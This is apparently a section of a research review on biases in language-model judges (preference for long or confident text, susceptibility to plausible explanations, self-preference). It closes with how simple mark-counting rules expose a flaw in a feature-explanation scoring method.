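Each bias needs testing in both people and models, because a bias they share doesn't show up as disagreement. Most of the experiments concern answers to questions, sometimes with a supporting explanation, so they apply to explanations of AI systems only by analogy.

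### Length and lists

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of length. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original one. An answer with five points then had ten, half of them repeats. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

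The test has a clear right answer, since repeating a list doesn't improve an answer. But with only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%. The padding is also crude, so a judge that detects a repeated list might still favour a long answer without repetition.

Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues described a "beauty bias", in which judges favour visually appealing text whether or not it is valid (cited in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, 2024).

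*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, measures several such biases in two steps. The first step examines cases in which people and model judges preferred different answers, and looks for features of presentation that the judges seem to favour. The second step takes cases in which people and the judge preferred the same answer, rewrites the text to change one of these features, and counts how often the judge reverses its choice. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers used 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model choices from five public datasets. The average reversal rates were:

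| Feature of presentation | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices after an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list. In a separate set of cases, it reversed 36.6% when an answer's length changed.

These rates probably overstate the effect of presentation alone. A comprehensive list may include more relevant content than the text it replaces, which would justify a different verdict. A judge may also reverse a close choice after any change of wording, so the rates are most informative when compared with the rate for a neutral paraphrase. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

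The first step also limits the method to finding biases that people don't share with models, or share less strongly. If people and models both like long answers, they make the same choices and leave no mismatch to learn from.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one experiment with 179 participants, the explanations came in three lengths and expressed three levels of confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions themselves, so they may have treated length as a sign of knowledge.

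Models may have learned their preference for length from people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite psychology research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on human preferences leads models to write that way. The same training could easily affect how models judge. The experiments don't show whether people or models have the stronger bias, because Zheng and colleagues counted choices between two versions of a text, while Steyvers and colleagues measured belief in a single answer.

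### Hedged and confident wording

A phrase like "I'm not sure, but" changes how an answer sounds without changing whether it is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced the EMBER benchmark, which tests how language-model judges react to such phrases. It contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and New Bing, a Microsoft chatbot, gave to factual questions. GPT-4o produced a hedged version and a confident version of each answer, and people edited them to sound natural.

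The judges received the question, a reference answer and the answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct:

| Judge | Plain wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
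| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Confident wording lowered the rate for four of the five judges and didn't raise it for the fifth. The main bias was against hedging. Newer models weren't always more robust, since hedged wording lowered GPT-4o's rate by 19 points but raised the rate of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, by two.

GPT-4o did better when it chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. It picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both had plain wording, and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. But hedges can reverse a comparison between two systems. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered that to 22.8%.

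Nine people did the same marking task, also with the reference answer. Three marked 100 answers with plain wording, three marked the confident versions, and three marked the hedged ones. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. GPT-4o's accuracy over the whole set fell from about 90% with plain wording to about 80% with hedges (calculated from the published rates). With so few people, chance could hide a human effect of up to about five points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. Hedging did make people agree less with one another, with an average kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.79 for plain wording.

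The reference answer probably explains much of the human result. Someone who can see that the right answer is "1930s" doesn't need to guess from the tone. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had no reference answer, and hedged explanations lowered their confidence, which was often sensible. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. EMBER deliberately breaks the link between wording and confidence by adding hedges to right and wrong answers alike. Its judges were wrong to react to the hedges mainly because the reference answer made them irrelevant.

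Confident wording can also distort the human ratings that researchers use to check judges. In an experiment with model outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive outputs and that assertiveness affected which errors they marked. It also found that overall human preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

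Hedging matters for feature descriptions because many features don't follow a clean rule. "Responds mostly to legal terms, though some examples don't fit" may be more accurate than "responds to legal terms". A judge with GPT-4o's bias might rate the unhedged description higher, and an explainer that revised its descriptions to raise its scores would learn to drop the qualification. EMBER used short factual answers, so the size of this effect on feature descriptions is unknown.

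### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Stronger models are still swayed by presentation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias and reports that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their benchmark, JUPE, keeps an answer fixed and changes only its explanation.

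JUPE consists of questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words to support its answers. For a chart of GDP per capita, for example, it wrote that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia is second from the bottom. Each judge saw the image, the question, the answer and sometimes an explanation, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings count as rejections.

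JUPE therefore tests judgments of answers. The judges didn't rate the explanations, which served only as arguments for the answers. These are the average rejection rates for 14 judges:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
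| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain explanation made the judges reject wrong answers 12.7 points less often, about the same effect as deliberate persuasion. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked. A filter for manipulative language would therefore do little to protect these judges.

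Extra text alone did not persuade judges. About 75 words of generic filler on "spatial arrangement" and "contextual clues", which never mentioned the answer, made them slightly stricter. The comparison is imperfect because the filler ends by claiming only "moderate confidence", and some judges mark down hedged text. But the explanations seem to have persuaded judges by arguing for the particular answer.

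Plausible explanations also led judges to accept wrong answers that they had called definitely incorrect when shown no explanation. Judges accepted these answers 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation and 10% of the time with filler.

#### Discriminability and criterion

Explanations made judges more willing to accept both wrong and correct answers. Signal detection theory separates this leniency from a change in the ability to tell the two apart. It assumes that a judge gauges how correct each answer seems and accepts those above some cut-off. Correct answers seem more correct on average, but some wrong answers seem more correct than some correct ones.

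Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the judge is lenient. With R for the share of wrong answers rejected and F for the share of correct answers rejected:

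- d′ = z(R) − z(F)
- c = ½ [z(R) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The average rates for the 14 judges give:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, R | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| z(R) | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| Correct answers rejected, F | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| z(F) | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
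| Criterion, c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The judges were already lenient without an explanation and became much more so with one. Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each judge before averaging, and found that the criterion, which measures leniency, changed by −0.39 (95% interval −0.50 to −0.29). Discriminability, the ability to tell right from wrong, changed by only +0.04, but the interval (−0.16 to +0.26) includes a modest loss or gain. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations leave discriminability unchanged.

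A bias can also affect both a rater's strictness and its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When GPT-4o marked GPT-4's answers in the EMBER test, hedging in those answers raised its criterion from −0.27 to +0.29, making it stricter, and lowered its discriminability from 2.37 to 1.84.

In JUPE, the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points on average with explanations, because they accepted more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy alone would therefore have hidden most of the result. The judges' leniency is clearer in estimates of GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy based on their verdicts. The model answered 47% of the main-set questions correctly, but at the average rejection rates, judges would pass 67% of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain explanations.

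#### The judges that resisted

The average drop of 12.7 points mainly describes small open-weight models. The eight open-weight judges had 2 to 32 billion parameters, and their average rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 21 points. The average for the six proprietary judges fell by only 1.5 points, because two of them rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain explanation |
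|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Average of eight open-weight judges | 46.1% | 25.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted in different ways. Gemini's criterion rose by the same amount, about 0.1, with a plain explanation and with filler, so the argument for the answer seems to have made no difference. Luna's discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain explanation, the largest gain of any judge. It also rose by 0.29 with filler, which suggests that part of the improvement did not come from the explanation's content.

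Luna was less resistant on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8% when it was given plain explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 92.5% to 90.8%. These drops amount to five and two answers out of 120, so they could easily be chance.

The proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting each provider offered, so the results may not carry over to the same models with more reasoning. When six open-weight judges reasoned step by step before their verdicts, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by about 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without the reasoning.

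Persuasive explanations also misled judges on questions they could usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues built a separate set of 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges got 93% of these questions right on their own, but persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong solutions to maths problems it could solve on its own. In a small test, it accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials. That number fell to 6 when it was told to reason step by step and to 3 when it was given a reference solution.

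Explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points when the explanation and answer formed one continuous response, compared with about 14 points when the two were presented separately. This is relevant to interpretability agents, which often present a conclusion and the argument for it together.

### People and plausible explanations

JUPE can't show whether people would do better than the judges. Four people checked whether 60 of its items had sound questions and readable, coherent explanations, but they didn't accept or reject the answers under the same conditions as the judges.

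In the closest human experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were right, came with an explanation, or linked to sources. People rated answers with explanations as better justified. Explanations also made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a more lenient criterion, the same change that Cai and colleagues found in most of their judges.

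Sources had a more useful effect, increasing reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reducing reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

The two experiments can't show whether people or models are easier to mislead, because JUPE's judges could check the image, while Kim and colleagues' participants often couldn't answer the questions themselves. The experiments do suggest that people and models err in the same direction, and a shared error can make a judge look more reliable than it is.

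A person and a language-model judge can agree more often even as both get worse at catching errors. If each independently rejects 42% of wrong answers, they give the same verdict on 51% of them (0.42² + 0.58²). If explanations lower both rejection rates to 30%, and the raters remain independent, they give the same verdict on 58% (0.3² + 0.7²).

Something similar could happen with explanations of features. A judge given the passages that activate a feature, a description of the feature and an agent's argument for the description is in a similar position to a JUPE judge given an image, an answer and an explanation. An evaluator could test for the effect by asking for a second verdict with the argument removed. If the JUPE results carry over, the judge would then reject more descriptions, both good and bad, and be about as good as before at telling them apart.

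### Instructions and corrections

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge about bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a prompt that names the bias to watch for, and a second pass in which the judge checks its verdict for bias and reconsiders. Its test judges include Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues tried warnings and other instructions on ten of their judges, using persuasive explanations. Without any explanation, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers.

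| Instruction added to the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference on average. The request to be conservative helped most, but mainly with two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, whose rejection rates for wrong answers each rose by over 20 points. The other eight judges gained about two points on average, so an evaluator would have to test the instruction on the judge they plan to use.

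The instruction to be conservative mainly moved the criterion, from −0.95 to −0.79. The persuasive explanations had moved it from −0.50 to −0.95, so the instruction reversed about a third of that shift. Discriminability rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

*Auditing the Judge* estimates statistically how much each feature of presentation affects a judge's choices, then subtracts that effect. The method needs no retraining, and EconoTimes reports that it corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts these biases caused.

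An evaluator who has some answers known to be wrong can also measure a judge's leniency and raise the pass mark to correct for it. But no pass mark can correct for low discriminability. JUPE's average rejection rates without an explanation give a d′ of 0.54. If the pass mark for a judge with that d′ were high enough to reject 90% of wrong answers, the judge would also reject about 77% of correct ones.

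## Experiments on judges favouring their own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from another source. It is hard to measure because a judge's own text may be better. A strong model that compares its answers with a weak model's should usually choose its own.

### Separating bias from quality

Suppose models A and B each write an explanation of the same thing, and each rates both explanations out of 10:

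| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by A | 8 | 7 |
| Explanation by B | 5 | 6 |

Judge A rates its own explanation three points above judge B's, while judge B rates its own one point below A's. Both judges rate A's explanation higher, so it is probably better, and these gaps alone don't show that A is biased or that B is modest. It is fairer to compare the two judges' scores for the same explanation. Each explanation gets one point more from its author than from the other judge.

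Even this doesn't show which judge is biased. The explanations might deserve 7 and 5, with each judge adding a point to its own. Or they might deserve 6 and 5, with A adding two points to its own and B adding a point to everything. Both cases produce the same four scores, so distinguishing them requires more judges or a trusted outside rating. A judge that gives higher scores to long or confident text will also seem to favour its own text if it writes that way.

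### Recognising their own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with ones by the other models and by people. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own more than 90% of the time. Across the differently trained versions, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

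Quality alone can't explain these preferences. If model A's summaries are better than model B's 60% of the time, an unbiased A would choose its own summaries 60% of the time and an unbiased B would choose its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models in the study. But Panickssery and colleagues had no outside rating of the summaries, so they could not tell how much of each judge's preference was due to quality.

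They also could not establish that recognition causes the preference. In one test they told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added an outside rating in *Beyond the Surface*. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer, minus the share in which that answer wins under a "gold" judgment. The gold judgment combines the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

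Subtracting the gold judgment's rate can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, choosing them 52.3% of the time when the gold judgment chose them 54.5% of the time. Without the subtraction, Qwen would appear to favour itself slightly, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

Against the same Llama model, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B. The smaller model's score may not reflect self-preference. If a model can't tell good answers from bad ones, it will choose its own about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 5% of comparisons, its DBG score will be about 45 points (50 minus 5).

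The second figure is smaller than the likely error in the gold judgment. In a check on 100 comparisons between two Llama models, people preferred the larger model's answer in 63% and the gold judgment favoured it in 66%. But people and the gold judgment agreed on only 74% of the comparisons, a kappa of about 0.43. With a sample this small, the gold rate could easily be ten points too high.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single style. This lowered the DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Style therefore seems to account for more than half of the measured bias in these two judges.

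### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can check answers to maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so these tasks need no gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such tasks and looked at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

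Both figures can be true because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 comparisons and wrong in the other 40. If the model prefers its own answer in 930 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, about 96% of its choices in its own favour are correct, yet it misses 85% of its own errors.

Having the judges reason at length before giving a verdict made them choose their own wrong answers less often. However, a judge may choose its own wrong answer just because, when checking, it repeats the mistake it made when solving the problem. It might then choose that answer no matter who wrote it.

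### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly, or less well than a competitor, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or worse answer. The judge then compared this substitute with the same competitor's answer. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to choose its own bad answer than the substitute. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

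| Judge and task | Chooses its own bad answer | Chooses another model's bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, on average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remains after this control, and that about half of the results are no longer statistically significant. When they repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose other models' worse summaries more often than their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so these results depend on its judgment.

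The 10.4% figure is a poor guide to any single judge. It matches the average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 reported cases, leaving out the news summaries. A case where the preference reversed, as with Llama 3.1 8B, counts as a reduction of more than 100% and lowers the figure. Qwen2.5 72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on maths, multiple choice and code, although its maths result rests on only 20 questions.

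The substitute's error could also have been more obvious than the judge's own, which would make self-preference look larger. But using only substitutes with the same wrong answer gave similar, though less precise, results.

Under this control, reasoning before the verdict did not help consistently, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned. This is compatible with the earlier finding that reasoning helps, because a judge that reasons may catch more wrong answers from every author and still score its own answers too highly.

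### Many judges and many authors

These studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with a larger version of the two-by-two comparison. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answer. This equals a rise of about 17 percentage points in the share of its seven head-to-head comparisons that the answer won.

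All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. The judges favoured their own answers even without seeing the authors' names, and showing the names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

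Scores and ranks gave different measures of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, evidently because it was a strict marker overall and less strict with its own answers. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out such differences in strictness and leaves a self-preference of only 0.17 points. In this study, self-preference therefore mattered more for ranking close answers than it would for passing or failing them at a fixed mark.

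Comparing judges on the same text rules out text quality as the reason their scores differ, but a judge that disagrees with the other seven could still be right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that might settle which judges are right.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to measure self-preference. They calculated how much more often a judge favoured its own or a related model's text than people did, then subtracted the same excess for unrelated judges. For example, if people choose a text 50% of the time, unrelated judges 54% and the related judge 60%, self-preference is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. It was between 5.2 and 11.0 points in 9 of 12 pairings of a judge with a related author model, and was larger for overall quality and naturalness than for safety. Only one person labelled each comparison, though a second person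 reviewed the label.

#### A taste that models share

The subtraction in *PRIMEAPE* also removes any preference that all the judges share, which can be much larger than self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

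Judges chose their own model's descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each author's popularity and each judge's preference for model-written text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. These judges compared model text with human text, whereas the medical judges compared models with one another, so the small effect here doesn't contradict the larger one in the medical experiment.

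A judge from another company is therefore only a partial remedy, because it removes the preference for the judge's own text but not any preferences that models share. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28).

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt. They first collected pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

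Of 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers and 9 favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. GPT-5 and Gemini determined which answers counted as equal in quality, so some of these differences may be disagreements with those two models.

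The new prompt made the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across the four judges tested. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.31 to about 0.09, so the other three improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper calculated the overall figure. The judges remained about as good at recognising answers that were clearly better. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes slightly increased its self-preference.

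### One model as explainer and judge

In interpretability, the same model often writes a feature's description and then grades or uses it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did both in the study of feature functions by Liu and colleagues. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), Gemini Flash wrote descriptions and scored them. The researchers tried GPT-4o-mini as a second explainer but kept Gemini Flash as the only scorer.

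Changing the explainer altered which features scored well. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75 and 0.85 for detection in the two networks studied, but only 0.30 and 0.13 for fuzzing. Because Gemini Flash was the only scorer, the results can't show whether one explainer wrote better descriptions or Gemini Flash was better at using its own descriptions.

No published experiment seems to measure self-preference in ratings of feature or circuit descriptions. The evidence comes from summaries, chat answers, maths, code and medical advice. The closest measurement comes from the study by Yang and colleagues, in which 16 prompts asked a model to explain something. Seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own explanations, by 0.25 on average, but the average over all 20 was only about 0.03. Both figures are rough, because two of the paper's tables give different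 values for the same judges. The prompts also asked for ordinary explanations, not for accounts of how a network works.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) has part of the design needed to test whether judges favour their own text. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families predicted a system's behaviour using LIME weights, SAE concepts or reasons written by a small Qwen model. No type of explanation had a consistent advantage across predictors and datasets. But only one model wrote the reasons, so they could not be compared with another author's.

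#### Familiar wording and shared understanding

A judge and a scorer could favour descriptions written by a copy of the same model for different reasons. Familiar wording could raise a judge's rating directly. It wouldn't by itself make a scorer's predictions more accurate, but they may be more accurate if the scorer interprets a description the same way as the copy that wrote it.

Suppose a feature responds to warranties and terms of service but not to court rulings, and a model describes it as "legal boilerplate". A copy of the model might apply the phrase to exactly the right passages, while a human reader also includes court rulings. The copy's high score would correctly show that the description works for the copy, but not that it works for people.

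Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all self-preference. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark.

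A model that explains its own behaviour might also have information that other explainers lack. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked predictor models how 18 models would answer slightly changed questions, with and without those models' explanations of their original answers. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models.

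*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage in a different test. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict their own behaviour from examples, but neither did better than the other model trained on the same examples. Even if self-knowledge does help, it can't account for a high score when the explainer describes a different network, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2.

#### A crossed design

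An experiment could separate these possibilities by having several models and some people describe the same features. The models and people would then each rate every description without knowing who wrote it, and use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows that including people is practical, since both people and model judges used the same explanations to predict a model's answers.

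Suppose model A rates its own descriptions higher than the other judges do. The predictions would help to explain why:

| Who predicts better from A's descriptions than from others' | Likely reason for A's higher ratings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A prefers familiar wording |
| Only A | A shares an understanding with its copy |
| A and other models, but not people | Models share an understanding that people lack |
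| Everyone, including people | A's descriptions are better and the other judges underrate them |

These causes could also occur together. To help separate them, a second round could have an unrelated model rewrite all the descriptions in one style. A preference for familiar wording should then shrink, as it did for the Llama judges, while a real advantage in prediction should mostly remain. People would have to check that the rewriting didn't change any meanings.

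The number of models matters more than the number of ratings for detecting whether judges favour their own text. Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a five-point preference. With five models and 200 choices for each combination of judge and author, the chance is 66%. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per combination increases it to 85%, while using eight models and keeping 200 choices per combination increases it to 86%. Including several models from each company would also show whether a judge favours related models' text as well as its own.

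## Tests of explanation scores that use no human opinion

A person and a model judge can both approve of a false explanation. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Both raters may find this convincing, because nothing in the wording reveals that the neuron stays inactive on "2001". Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the network. Having people do a scorer's prediction task only partly solves this, because flawed test passages can affect both the people and the scorer.

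Researchers can also test a score by experiment, without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanation. They can replace the explanation with a wrong one, replace the network with an untrained one, repeat the scoring with new passages, or use the explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs.

### Scoring features by counting marks

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested simple rules on fuzzing, the task of deciding whether marked tokens fit a feature's description. The rules used neither the description nor the words of the passage.

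Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their scores. A stored fuzzing run for the small language model GPT-2 has 25 passages, usually 17 tokens long. Twenty of them activate the feature and five do not. The website's code marks the two groups differently:

- In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
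- In a non-activating passage, it marks tokens at positions chosen by a random sampler. The number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

The code leaves weakly active tokens unmarked in activating passages, but includes them when it sets how many tokens to mark in non-activating ones. Suppose every activating passage has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. The code marks only the first two, but it marks four tokens in each non-activating passage. Anyone who noticed this could get every item right by counting the marked tokens.

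In the real GPT-2 runs, non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. Under Chen's count rule, the answer is "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to non-activating passages. Chen tested the rule on 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features. It scored 0.969 on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones. The language models that did the task with the description scored 0.838, and guessing gives 0.5. All but one of the runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

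The count rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in non-activating passages. Other rules do without that number:

| Answer "yes" if | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The passage doesn't have the known number of marks | 0.969 |
| It has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run | 0.905 |
| Its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 |
| Its ninth token is marked | 0.979 |
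| *Model scorers, using the description* | *0.838* |

Chen devised the second and third rules after seeing the data, which makes their scores optimistic. But they did almost as well on 500 new features in a test planned in advance, scoring 0.902 and 0.913 against 0.844 for the model scorers. Only 27 runs were available for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. On those runs, the count rule scored 0.981 and the model scorers 0.794, but neither of the rules that work without the number was clearly better than the model scorers.

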